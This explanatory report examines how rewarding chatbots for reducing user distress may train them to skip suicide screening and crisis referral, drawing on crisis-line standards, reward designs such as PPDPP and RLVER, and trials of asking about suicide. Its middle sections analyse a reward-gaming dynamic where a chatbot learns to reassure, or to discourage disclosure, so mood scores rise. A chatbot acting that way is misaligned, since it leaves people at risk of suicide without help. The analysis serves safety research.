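# Crisis referral and escalation when chatbots are rewarded for reducing user distress

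## What do crisis support and reward training involve?

Emotional-support chatbots talk with people who feel lonely, anxious, bereaved or otherwise distressed. Like general assistants such as ChatGPT, they run on large language models, and people in serious danger turn to both. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million of ChatGPT's weekly users indicate a suicide plan or intent in their conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, their study of a safety test for chatbots.

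Some developers train supportive chatbots with a distress-reduction reward, a score that rises when the user's measured distress falls and is low or negative when distress continues. Crisis services expect anyone who talks to a person at risk to take these crisis steps: ask about suicide, name the danger, and direct the person to human help. Does training on a distress-reduction reward discourage a chatbot from taking crisis steps with a user who may be suicidal? If so, what changes to the reward, or to the system around the chatbot, would restore those steps without pushing hotlines on people who do not need them?

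### What a crisis counsellor does

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the United States' national crisis line, a network of more than 200 local centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. Its counsellors need not be clinicians and include volunteers and peer supporters who have completed compulsory training, according to *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025), a set of service standards from SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the line.

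988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Screening means asking directly about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and past attempts. The companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets two opening questions. One asks about thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and the other is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors may use their own words if they get the same information. The guide recommends asking within roughly five minutes on the phone, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation, because an attempt may already be under way and the counsellor would have to deal with that first.

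Listening comes first and continues throughout. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, which is written for mental health practitioners rather than hotline volunteers, emphasizes it even more. It warns against checklists and leading questions ("You're not feeling suicidal, are you?") and says that specific questions about thoughts and plans are never enough on their own. It suggests opening, for example, by mentioning that many people have thoughts of ending their lives and then asking whether this person has. The American line sets a minimum, while the English guidance prefers open exploration, but both require the volunteer or practitioner to raise the subject.

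If the person says yes, the counsellor has to judge how urgent the danger is. At 988, the safety assessment covers desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers", the things that hold the person back. Risk is imminent when the counsellor believes that, unless someone acts, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. NHS England rejects the labels of low, medium and high risk. It reports that four in five people in contact with UK mental health services who die by suicide were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. A reassuring rating is therefore a poor reason to drop the subject, although the figure alone does not prove the ratings worthless, since a very large low-risk group can produce most of the deaths even at a low rate. NHS England advises practitioners to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period instead, as in "I'm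 very concerned about their safety today".

Counsellor and caller then agree a safety plan. SAMHSA describes safety planning as a brief, collaborative intervention that lowers acute risk, and lists six parts:

- the warning signs of a crisis
- ways of coping alone
- people and places that offer distraction
- family or friends who can help
- professionals and crisis lines
- a safer environment, with less access to anything dangerous

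The plan usually contains referrals, which tell someone about a hotline, clinician, emergency service or trusted person and encourage them to make contact. Escalation moves the case to another human or to a stricter system. A counsellor escalates by bringing in a supervisor, making a "warm hand-off" (passing the person to another worker while the person is still present), or requesting an emergency team. A chatbot that displays the number 988 has only made a referral, because the user still has to place the call.

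An invented text conversation shows the steps in order. Maya writes late at night that she has lost her job of eleven years and can't see the point of anything. The counsellor says that eleven years is a long time to give to a place, and asks what tonight has been like. Maya says she is tired, and that everyone would manage better without her. "Sometimes when people feel like a burden they think about suicide," the counsellor writes. "Have you been thinking about killing yourself, tonight or this week?" Maya says yes, most nights. She has not hurt herself today, but she has a plan, and she doesn't trust herself once her flatmate leaves for work in the morning. The counsellor replies, "I'm worried about you. You have a plan, and you're telling me that tomorrow morning may not be safe." Together they agree that Maya will wake her flatmate, ask her to stay home, and let her take charge of anything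 Maya might use to hurt herself. The counsellor directs Maya to a local crisis team and stays in the conversation until she has reached someone there. If Maya had refused every option and said she was about to act, the counsellor would have called a supervisor and, if nothing else worked, sent emergency services without her consent.

Counsellors are to ask everyone about suicide, but they rarely take that last measure of sending an ambulance or the police. 988 Lifeline requires the least invasive intervention that will keep the person safe, access to a supervisor at all hours, and a review after every emergency dispatch. Drapeau (2024) counted dispatches at centres that reported such data in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, an analysis for the organisation that runs the network. Across four financial years, these centres sent emergency services on 38,759 of nearly two million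 calls, or 2.0 per cent. Even among calls they classed as imminent risk, about a quarter ended in a dispatch with the caller's agreement and about a quarter in one without it. These shares are approximate because centres keep their records differently.

Bentley and colleagues, most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, apply these duties to chatbots. Their scoring guide, VERA-MH, rates whether a chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a clear and direct question, guides the user to human care, stays supportive, and keeps to its limits as an AI. A 988 counsellor screens every contact, since each has chosen to reach a suicide prevention service. Under VERA-MH, by contrast, a chatbot should ask about risk only when something the user says points to it, so the chatbot has to notice the hint first. Unprompted safety questions lower its score slightly.

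### How reward training works

A language model can give many possible replies in any conversation, and its policy is its learned tendency to choose some over others. Reinforcement learning changes the policy through trial and scoring. The model writes a reply, called an action, and after the conversation continues, a program assigns a number, called the reward. After many trials, an algorithm adjusts the model so that replies that earned more than usual become more likely and those that earned less become less likely. Designers don't have to specify the right words, but training reinforces any behaviour that tends to raise the reward, including habits they didn't intend.

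Training takes thousands of conversations, and it would be inappropriate to use trial and error on distressed people. Developers therefore often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person seeking help. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator estimates the character's feelings, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation ends when the character's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The 500 training scenarios cover emotional struggles, academic stress, conflicts with other people and plans for the future. The model being trained is instructed to talk to the simulated user as a friend,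 and to improve the user's mood or make the friendship closer.

The reward can come at the end of the conversation or after each turn. Wang and colleagues use the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward for the whole dialogue. Suppose that score rises from 30 to 70 over ten replies, but a clumsy fourth reply makes the user feel worse for a while. An end-of-conversation reward credits all ten replies equally, whereas a per-turn reward marks the fourth one down. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *EIBench* that final scores cannot show which turn helped or hurt, and their training method adds the simulator's turn-by-turn changes to the final result.

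*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a simpler per-turn scheme for systems that help users complete a task. Each reply is scored +1, 0 or −1 based on the simulated user's next emotion, and training favours candidate replies that score higher than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation. Scoring a reply sooner leaves less time for it to have a good effect.

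Developers also limit how much training can change the model. They usually start with a model that already writes sensible replies, often after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example conversations. Without a limit, reinforcement learning can make the model produce strange or repetitive text that scores well. To prevent this, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a chosen number, usually written β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every reply the same probability as the starting model and grows as those probabilities diverge. Raising β keeps the model closer to the starting model and reduces the reward's influence. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) applies this kind of KL penalty to a model for mental health support.

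Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, separately restricts how much any single update can change the policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, which the KL penalty discourages. The penalty applies whether the model's existing behaviour is good or bad, so it discourages a model that already asks about suicide from stopping and one that never asks from starting.

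Rewards for emotional support can be based on the quality of the reply rather than the user's mood. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains a separate reward model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, and uses it to score each new reply by its estimated quality. A reply with a crisis step could score highly even if the user stayed upset, provided the preferred examples contained such steps.

### How developers measure distress

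Rewarding a chatbot for reducing distress requires a measure of distress, and the most direct is self-report. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) used interviews with suicidal callers, of whom nearly 98 per cent thought the call had helped and 88.1 per cent said it had stopped them from killing themselves. A chatbot can similarly ask users to rate their mood before and after a conversation. Self-report is the only measure that comes from the person concerned, but it covers only people who reply, usually once the conversation is over. NHS England also cautions that shame or fear leads some people to deny being suicidal.

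The number can also come from a model's judgement of what the person writes. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and Crisis Text Line, an American service whose trained volunteers work under live professional supervision. A language model gave each message one of 37 emotion labels. The study then used a dictionary of emotional tone to convert each label into a distress score between 0 and 1, high for fear or sadness and low for gratitude or joy. The scores were used for research, not training, but a developer could use the same kind of score in a reward.

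The model makes important mistakes. It labelled one message hopeful because the texter mentioned a son who sometimes understood, although the texter also wrote of feeling alone and hiding it from the children. The study also suggests that such scores change slowly. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1 per cent of the time, even with a trained volunteer replying.

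In simulator-based training, the score describes a simulated user, so it doesn't measure a real person's feelings, but it is easy to produce after every reply. Wang and colleagues track one emotion score. Zhu and colleagues track two, the strength of negative emotion and the user's willingness to trust and engage, because relief and a better relationship are different things. Wang and colleagues support their score by citing its correlation with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how far someone feels understood and accepted by another person. This correlation is reasonable evidence about empathy but very little evidence about safety. In a study by Bentley and colleagues, which used different simulators, clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were.

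However developers measure distress, it is also different from danger. A high-risk state is a point in a conversation where the user may be in danger of suicide or self-harm, and the user can sound calm at that point. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan or intention to do so even minutes before.

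## How could rewarding calmer users discourage asking about suicide?

A developer could unintentionally train a chatbot to avoid the subject of suicide. Asking about it may upset the user or lengthen the conversation. If the reward falls for either reason and includes no credit for harm the question might prevent, training could make the chatbot ask less often. This reasoning can be checked against the published scoring rules of PPDPP and RLVER, two research systems for emotional support.

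### PPDPP: a verdict after each exchange

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a small model called PPDPP to plan supportive conversations. At each turn, PPDPP reads the conversation so far and picks one of eight support strategies. A larger model (ChatGPT, in the main experiments) turns that strategy into a reply of one short sentence. ChatGPT also plays the patient and, in a third role, judges how the patient is doing. Only the planner learns, first by imitating human-labelled conversations from ESConv, a collection of 1,300 emotional-support cases, and then by practising on simulated patients whose problems come from the same collection.

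After each exchange the judging model answers a multiple-choice question, "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" A program converts the answer into a number:

| Verdict | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1.0 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better, but the issue remains | 0.5 |
| The issue has been solved | 1.0 |

The judging model answers ten times, with some randomness, and the program averages the results. If the average reaches 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the last turn's reward is that average. Otherwise, the turn's reward is −0.1 and the conversation goes on. After eight turns without success, the conversation ends as a failure, and the last turn's reward is the average at that point.

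The 0.1 penalty discourages long conversations. If the average reaches 0.7 after the third exchange, the conversation earns −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.5. If the planner spends two more exchanges on difficult questions and the patient ends up feeling just as good, the total is 0.3. If the patient feels no different from the start after all eight turns, the total is −1.2.

Small dips in mood also reduce the reward. Nine verdicts of "better" and one of "the same" average only 0.4, so the conversation continues and the reward falls by another 0.1. Because the conversation ends as soon as the average reaches 0.5, the planner cannot comfort the patient first and raise a harder subject afterwards.

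As one would expect from these rules, reinforcement learning raised the planner's success rate on test cases from 73 to 85 per cent and cut the average conversation from 5.24 turns to 4.56. The judging model's verdicts closely matched human labels, scoring 93.4 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. This is good evidence that the verdicts track how the patient seems to feel, which is the only thing the model is asked to judge.

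### RLVER: the user's mood at the end

RLVER, the Tencent project described earlier, trains the model that writes the replies. Wang and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the simulated user's final emotion score by 100, so a user who finishes at 70 produces a reward of 0.70, and one whose score falls to zero produces none. At 100, the simulated user thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. Extra turns don't reduce the reward, so reaching 70 slowly produces the same reward as reaching it quickly, if the conversation stays within the turn limit.

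A single reply can raise or lower the score by at most ten points, or 0.10 of reward. The simulator's instructions define "emotion" broadly, as a mixture of the character's mood and how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation. The score is supposed to rise when a reply suits the character's hidden intention and fall when it doesn't. All the training scenarios draw on just eight intentions. Some characters want to hear that they were not at fault, or to be praised for something they did. Others want deep empathy, a patient listener, useful advice, or help understanding themselves, the problem or other people's motives. None wants help staying safe, so a question about suicide would seldom be what the character wants.

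The standard simulated user is fairly receptive and may respond warmly even to general support that misses its hidden goal. Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding and reserved version, and models trained with it did worse, even when tested against demanding users. They suggest that these conversations rarely got far enough for practical suggestions to be appropriate, which would explain why the model's skill at offering them declined. Skill at referral could decline for a similar reason, because referral usually comes after the user has begun to talk openly.

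With the standard simulator, the best RLVER model's score on an emotional-support test rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent in that run, and praise also increased markedly. Advice stayed rare throughout, but its average effect on the user's emotion went from about −4 points to slightly positive. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned when and how to give advice, which suggests that a reward based on mood doesn't teach only avoidance. The result doesn't show whether this extends to referral, because the training curves for advice cover only suggestions specific to the user's situation and exclude a separate category, listed in the paper's appendix, for suggesting a counsellor or other professional help.

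### Later systems with similar rewards

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) still uses the four-level scale for ESConv, with the same numbers, and describes its rewards as consistent with those of PPDPP and three other planners, DPDP, LDPP and UDP. A fixed language model proposes four of the eight strategies, and a small trained network chooses the one it predicts will earn the most reward. Conversations again have a limit of eight turns, but they last fewer than three on average, with success rates above 94 per cent. By comparison, the 988 guide allows a counsellor five to seven text messages to reach the first question about suicide.

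For a second collection, ExTES, Rakib and colleagues leave out the "better" verdict and list a reward of 0.5 for a patient who feels the same. A conversation can then earn a positive reward while the patient is still distressed, so the pressure to calm the patient should be weaker.

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) still uses the four levels to evaluate supportive conversations and counts "somewhat better" as a success. *MICA* (2026) keeps the general idea but changes the measure. It represents the user's unmet needs for empathy as a point in space and rewards each reply for moving that point closer to zero.

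In EIBench, Zhu and colleagues give equal weight at each turn to the two scores they track:

reward for the turn = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in trust ÷ 100)

A question that makes the user ten points more upset and ten points more trusting therefore earns zero for that turn instead of a loss. EIBench also scores the final state against a realistic good outcome for each scenario. For example, when the chatbot has to hold a boundary the user dislikes, it can succeed without making the user content. Crisis steps could benefit from the same allowance if a developer wrote scenarios that needed them.

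Some developers don't reward mood. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a growing use of rubrics, which are written criteria for a good reply that an evaluating model uses to assign a reward. A rubric can include asking about suicide as easily as warmth. The argument here applies to rewards based on the user's state, which a given supportive chatbot may not have.

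### What the rewards leave out

PPDPP's eight strategies are asking a question, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestions, reflecting feelings, information, paraphrasing, and "others", which means general chat. The list includes reassurance but not screening or referral. The model that writes the replies could ask about suicide when the planner selects "question", or mention a hotline under "information" or "suggestions". But the planner learns only whether questions in general tend to work at that point in a conversation, so it can't learn to favour asking about suicide in a high-risk state.

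PPDPP and DialogXpert also limit the harm that the reward can do, because training never changes the model that writes their replies. If that model tended to mention a crisis line before training, it should still do so, although the planner may give it fewer opportunities. RLVER trains the writing model itself, so its reward can directly change the words of a crisis step.

Neither reward includes anything that happens after the last message. Two RLVER conversations that end at 70 both earn 0.70, even if one user would have been safe and the other would have attempted suicide that night. Collecting more simulated conversations wouldn't help, because the simulation stops when the conversation ends. To make the reward reflect the harm, a developer would have to add it to the simulation or subtract a penalty when the chatbot skips a required crisis step.

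A user can also seem better by disclosing less. Suppose Maya, the caller in the earlier example, hints that people would manage better without her, and the chatbot replies by praising her strength. She feels that the subject is unwelcome and writes, "Thanks, that helps. I'm going to try to sleep." PPDPP's judging model receives only the transcript, in which a sad person has become grateful, so it could reasonably conclude that she "feels better." The conversation ends early with a good reward, and training makes similar praise more likely.

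RLVER has some protection against this. Its simulator writes out the character's private thoughts before changing the score, so a character who is hiding despair should keep a low score even after a polite goodbye. This protection works only if the simulator gives the character something to hide, and it disappears if a developer scores real conversations, where private thoughts are unavailable. A model that sees only the text can miss distress, as Gong and colleagues' model did when it labelled a lonely texter's message hopeful. It is unknown whether training on such scores teaches chatbots to keep users from disclosing despair, but the scoring rules don't discourage it.

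### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can respond to Maya's hint in two ways. If it reassures her, she thanks it and finishes with a score of 0.70. If it asks about suicide, she says yes, and the chatbot tells her she is in danger and urges her to wake her flatmate and contact a crisis line. She is shaken and finishes at 0.60. These scores are invented, but in RLVER one badly received reply can lower the final score by up to 0.10 if the user's mood doesn't recover.

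Assume that the chatbot initially asks half the time, and that the developer uses a KL penalty. The policy that does best on average reward minus the penalty then has a known form:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β is the strength of the penalty. Replies with higher rewards become more probable, and a smaller β strengthens this effect. With β = 0.05, the odds of asking are multiplied by exp((0.60 − 0.70) ÷ 0.05), which is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The starting odds were even, so the new share of asking is 0.135 ÷ 1.135, or about 12 per cent, down from 50 per cent because of a difference in mood that Maya might barely notice.

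If Maya instead feels relieved that someone has finally asked, and finishes at 0.75, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.72. The share of asking rises to 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or about 73 per cent, so the same reward and penalty now encourage the crisis step.

Other starting points and penalties give these results:

| Starting share of asking | Final score after asking | β | New share of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
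| 50% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In every row the score after reassurance is 0.70. A strong penalty preserves most of the original behaviour, and a model that nearly always asked about suicide before training still asks more than half the time afterwards. A model that seldom asked before training almost stops asking.

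The formula gives the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. It also assumes a particular penalty. Deng and colleagues use a basic learning rule without a penalty, and the policy that earns the most reward is then to choose the higher-scoring option every time, however small the gap. The 12 per cent figure illustrates how large an effect a modest difference can have, and is not a forecast for any existing chatbot.

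### The conditions the argument needs

The incentive against asking about suicide depends mostly on whether the user feels worse after the question and still feels worse when the score is taken. In the worked example, where reassuring the user ends at a score of 0.70, the incentive disappears if asking also ends at 0.70, and any higher score favours asking. Crisis Text Line data offer some evidence of how people in crisis respond to the question.

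When the reward covers only a short period, it is more likely to record a drop in mood from which the user hasn't yet recovered. Maya might be upset for ten minutes and relieved by morning, after her flatmate has stayed home and a crisis worker has called. A score taken at the end of the chat would miss the relief. PPDPP makes the problem worse by penalizing each extra exchange, so it can discourage asking even when the user's final mood is the same. Some developers use rewards that look further ahead. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes one such method, RLFF-ESC, as rewarding simulated future outcomes of the interaction. This would help account for delayed relief, but it wouldn't make the chatbot more careful about danger unless the simulated future could include a suicide attempt.

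The incentive in the example depends on the reward for both conversations being settled when the user logs off, which leaves out any later harm. If the reward fell sharply when a user who hadn't been asked about suicide later came to harm, reassurance would no longer be the model's safer way to earn reward with users at high risk, even if asking made them feel worse.

A reward can discourage asking about suicide even when every suicidal user in training responds well to the question, because other users outnumber them. Suppose that users at real risk finish at 0.75 when the chatbot asks, because they are relieved, while users who are merely sad find the question jarring and finish at 0.60. Reassurance gives 0.70 in both groups, and the chatbot can't tell them apart from the hint alone. If 5 per cent of the users who drop such hints are at risk, the average reward for asking is 0.6075, and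 the rate of asking still falls from 50 to about 14 per cent. Asking matches reassurance only when two thirds of these users are at risk.

A chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would avoid this problem, because it could learn to ask one about suicide and reassure the other. It would need enough high-risk examples to learn the difference, and none of RLVER's eight hidden intentions was designed to produce them. Having few such examples does have a safety benefit, because if training contains hardly any situations in which the starting model would ask about suicide, the reward will rarely penalise asking. The model may then keep its original habit of asking, unless it generalises from ordinary sadness to crisis.

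The example also depends on reassurance working, and simulated users may be too easily comforted. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models playing people in distress tend to disclose clearly, accept a new way of looking at things and cheer up within a few turns. A simulator like that inflates the score for soothing replies. Users who are harder to comfort might reject empty reassurance, which would shrink or reverse the score gap between reassuring Maya and asking her about suicide.

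### When evaluations repeat the incentive

A developer chooses between models by testing them, so a test that favours calm users can discourage crisis steps even if the training reward doesn't. Yang and colleagues tried to make testing more demanding by asking eight experienced counsellors to play difficult help-seekers in conversations with eight Chinese-language systems. The counsellors drew on cases from their own practice. Each talked to three systems, rated them, and then gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

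The counsellors reported that the systems often missed indirect signs of high risk, treating them as ordinary distress or "casual closing remarks". A goodbye is the ending that earns the most reward in an RLVER conversation, but it can also be something a counsellor would want to ask about.

The rating scales measure little of this. Yang and colleagues used ten general measures from earlier work, each scored from 1 to 5. "Mood Improvement" gives a 1 to replies that cause or worsen negative feelings, including defensiveness and obvious discomfort. "Safety" concerns the user's boundaries. It gives a 1 to replies that are offensive or coercive, or that forcefully interfere with the user's decisions and cause obvious discomfort. Replies with implicit judgement, too much instruction or pressure get a 2, and a 5 requires complete respect for the user's autonomy. The Safety scale doesn't cover recognising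 suicide risk or directing the user to help.

The counsellor who told Maya, "I'm worried about you," and persuaded her to wake her flatmate could score high on both scales if Maya felt relieved. If she bristled and the counsellor persisted, an evaluator following the wording could mark the reply down twice, for her discomfort and for the pressure. A chatbot that accepted her first refusal and wished her good night might well get the higher "Safety" score. This is an interpretation of the scales, as Yang and colleagues didn't test how firm referrals score. An evaluator could also credit a good referral under "Helpfulness", which rewards concrete suggestions the user can act on.

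The counsellors' ratings are consistent with "Safety" measuring something other than crisis response. The general-purpose chatbot Doubao averaged 4.33 for Safety and the specialised system EmoLLM averaged 4.00, although missed risk signals were among the main complaints in the interviews. Three counsellors rated each system, so these averages are only descriptive, and the complaints may have concerned some systems more than others.

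Yang and colleagues added four measures of their own after the interviews. Two should help indirectly. "Deep Emotional Understanding" rewards a chatbot for recognizing what an ambiguous or evasive remark implies, and "Guided Exploration" rewards it for asking open questions before offering advice. Either could reward a chatbot for noticing Maya's hint and following it up. The other two reward balance and sincerity, and none of the four requires a crisis step.

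The automated part of the study then tested 17 systems on 50 difficult cases, using a simulated user who could be guarded, resistant or volatile and a language model as the evaluator. Even the best overall performer, GPT-5.4, averaged 1.52 for "Mood Improvement", 69 per cent below its score with cooperative users, while its "Safety" score remained at 4.06. Because of the safety controls on language models, the simulator was not instructed to produce high-risk signals, and Yang and colleagues caution against treating the results as a test of crisis intervention. A developer who reads only the "Safety" scores could easily mistake them for such a test.

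## Do suicide questions and referrals make people feel worse at first?

How people feel after being asked about suicide largely determines whether a distress-reduction reward discourages the question. The evidence comes mostly from human counsellors and research questionnaires, and the results depend on how soon after the question people are assessed. Distress tends to rise slightly in the message after a question of any kind. In trials that follow up minutes or days later, asking about suicide does no harm on average. Callers to crisis lines are, on average, less distressed at the end of the call than at the start. None of these studies measures mood before and after a chatbot asks about suicide, and few separate the effect of one crisis step from that of the rest of the conversation.

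### One message later

EMPATH, Gong and colleagues' Crisis Text Line study, comes closest to measuring distress as a per-turn reward would. It scores distress from 0 to 1 in about 60,000 messages from grieving texters. For each volunteer reply, it measures the change in score from the texter's message before the reply to the one after. A model sorts the replies into the same eight categories that PPDPP's planner chooses from, so the results suggest what such a planner might learn from real texters.

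On average, distress rose slightly after questions and after restatements of what the texter had said. It fell after reassurance and suggestions, and fell less after reflections of feeling. The largest average fall came after information, but that estimate was very uncertain. Information made up only 3.5 per cent of replies, compared with 24.3 per cent for questions and 37.4 per cent for reassurance. A reward based on these changes would favour informing and reassuring people over asking them questions.

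The changes are not causal effects, however, and Gong and colleagues don't treat them as such. One difficulty is that the scoring makes disclosure look like deterioration. A message labelled "overwhelm" scores 0.704 for distress, and one labelled "hopeless" scores 0.940. If a volunteer asks an overwhelmed texter what is going on and the texter admits to feeling hopeless, the distress score rises by 0.236, even if the texter felt hopeless all along. Gong and colleagues similarly suggest that questions invite people to say more before their distress starts to fall.

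Volunteers are also likely to ask questions while they are still learning what is wrong, and to offer resources once the texter has calmed down and the conversation is closing. Texters who want to hear about a resource may already be feeling better than those who don't. A message labelled "gratitude" has a distress score of only 0.078, so a texter who thanks a volunteer for a link just to be polite appears almost completely relieved.

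The "question" category also covers everything from "How long ago did she die?" to "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", and the study reports one average for all of them. "Information" likewise includes far more than crisis lines. EMPATH therefore does not estimate how distress changes after suicide screening or a crisis referral.

The emotion labels are rough. On 493 messages that people had also labelled, the model chose the same label as they did, out of 37 emotions, 30.2 per cent of the time when it could see the preceding conversation. Many of its errors were near misses that barely change the score, such as "worthlessness" for "hopeless". The dictionary of emotional tone also counts "longing" as positive, even in conversations about people who have died, as well as a label that includes self-doubt.

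The results are better over whole conversations, of which 90.9 per cent began with a negative message from the texter and 70.9 per cent ended with a positive one. A preliminary run in the study's appendix found positive endings in 63.7 per cent, so the share depends on the labelling method. Distress often fell late in the conversation. The study sorts conversations into five patterns of roughly equal size, and in two of them at least 60 per cent of the fall in distress came in the last quarter. In a third, distress stayed high to the end.

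Gong and colleagues also contrast two ways of offering information. In a paraphrased exchange from Crisis Text Line, a volunteer asks whether the texter would like a resource for people who have lost a child, GriefNet, and explains that it has a community of people in similar situations. The texter accepts and thanks the volunteer warmly. In an exchange that a language model invented, the volunteer lists texting again, calling 988 and going to an emergency room. The texter doubts things will get that bad but supposes the information is good to know.

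This comparison of one real conversation with one synthetic conversation is an illustration and can't show that matched resources calm people more than generic ones. The two resources also serve different purposes, since an online grief community, unlike 988, can't respond to an emergency. Still, *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* offers some support for the idea that fit matters. In its interviews with suicidal young adults, bad experiences typically involved conversations that felt robotic or poorly tailored to the person.

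### Trials of asking about suicide

Many clinicians have worried that asking about suicide could prompt suicidal thoughts. In one survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues cite that survey in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), which reviews 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None of the 13 found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

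The review includes a randomised trial from 2005 in which 1,172 high-school students answered a questionnaire about suicide, while 1,170 others answered no sensitive questions. Two days later, the students asked about suicide were less distressed than the comparison group. EMPATH lacks this kind of evidence because its volunteers used their judgement to decide whom to ask, whereas the trial assigned the questions at random.

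Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, found that asking does no harm on average. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant iatrogenic effect (harm caused by the assessment itself). *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal thoughts (g = −0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation). Participants' odds of suicidal behaviour afterwards were also about 29 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.714).

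Both benefits need some discounting. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, a summary for practitioners, separates the results of Blades and colleagues by study design:

| Outcome | Same people before and after | Compared with people who saw no suicide-related content |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Small fall after interviews, no change after surveys (10 samples) | No rise immediately or two days later (6 samples) |
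| Suicidal thoughts | Small fall (4 samples) | No effect (7 samples) |
| Suicide attempts | Not reported | Fewer attempts (4 samples) |

The fall in suicidal thoughts appears only in the studies without a comparison group, and some of those participants would have improved anyway. The comparison studies, with 7,398 people, are better evidence that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts than that it reduces them. The result for attempts comes from comparison studies, but "suicide-related content" includes information and discussion as well as questions, so asking may not be the cause.

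Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed eight studies that compared people researchers had asked about suicide or self-harm with people they hadn't. They found that asking had no statistically significant effect on distress, self-harm or suicidal behaviour, either immediately or later. They still want more trials with a low risk of bias before firmly concluding that asking is harmless.

Repeated asking, which a chatbot with regular users might do, also looks safe on average. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a year-long study by Hennefield and colleagues (2026) of 192 children, most of them aged 8 to 12. Children with a history of suicidal thoughts (the higher-risk group) answered screening questions weekly, and the others monthly. The higher-risk group's odds of reporting suicidal thoughts hardly changed over time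 (odds ratio 0.99). The lower-risk group's odds ratio was 1.04, just short of statistical significance, though only 1.6 per cent of that group's answers were positive. Every child answered the questions, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

Averages can hide bad reactions in some people. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, who rated their suicidality at the beginning and end of 764 assessment sessions. The ratings rose in 16.4 per cent of sessions, fell in 17.5 per cent, and did not change in about two thirds. Yet 77 per cent of the women had a rise in at least one session. In another set of interviews, with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidality, 57 per cent felt better at the end and 22 per cent felt worse. Most of those who felt worse said the interview had reminded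 them of their difficulties or made them feel ashamed, and several expected the feeling to pass.

These results transfer only partly to a chatbot. The participants had agreed to take part in research, ethics committees had approved the studies, and the questions came from an interviewer or a form. Someone who opens a chatbot for comfort hasn't given that kind of consent, and might find the question more jarring than a research participant would, or more of a relief.

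There is much less evidence on telling people they may be in danger, and the closest trial concerns depression. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reanalyses DISCOVER, a randomised trial that gave people feedback after an online depression test. The feedback didn't worsen depression or people's emotional response to their symptoms, but the analysis couldn't rule out an increase in suicidal thoughts after feedback that wasn't tailored to the person. Because this was a secondary analysis, the result is more a reason to run a better trial than a cause for alarm. Feedback on a depression test is also very different from a counsellor telling Maya, who has just described a plan, that tomorrow morning may not be safe.

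### From the start of a crisis call to the end

Crisis-line studies cover whole conversations with people in crisis, but their designs are weaker. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed 33 studies and judged 80 per cent to be at high risk of bias. Most of the studies had no comparison group. Since people tend to call when they feel especially bad, some would have felt better half an hour later without any help.

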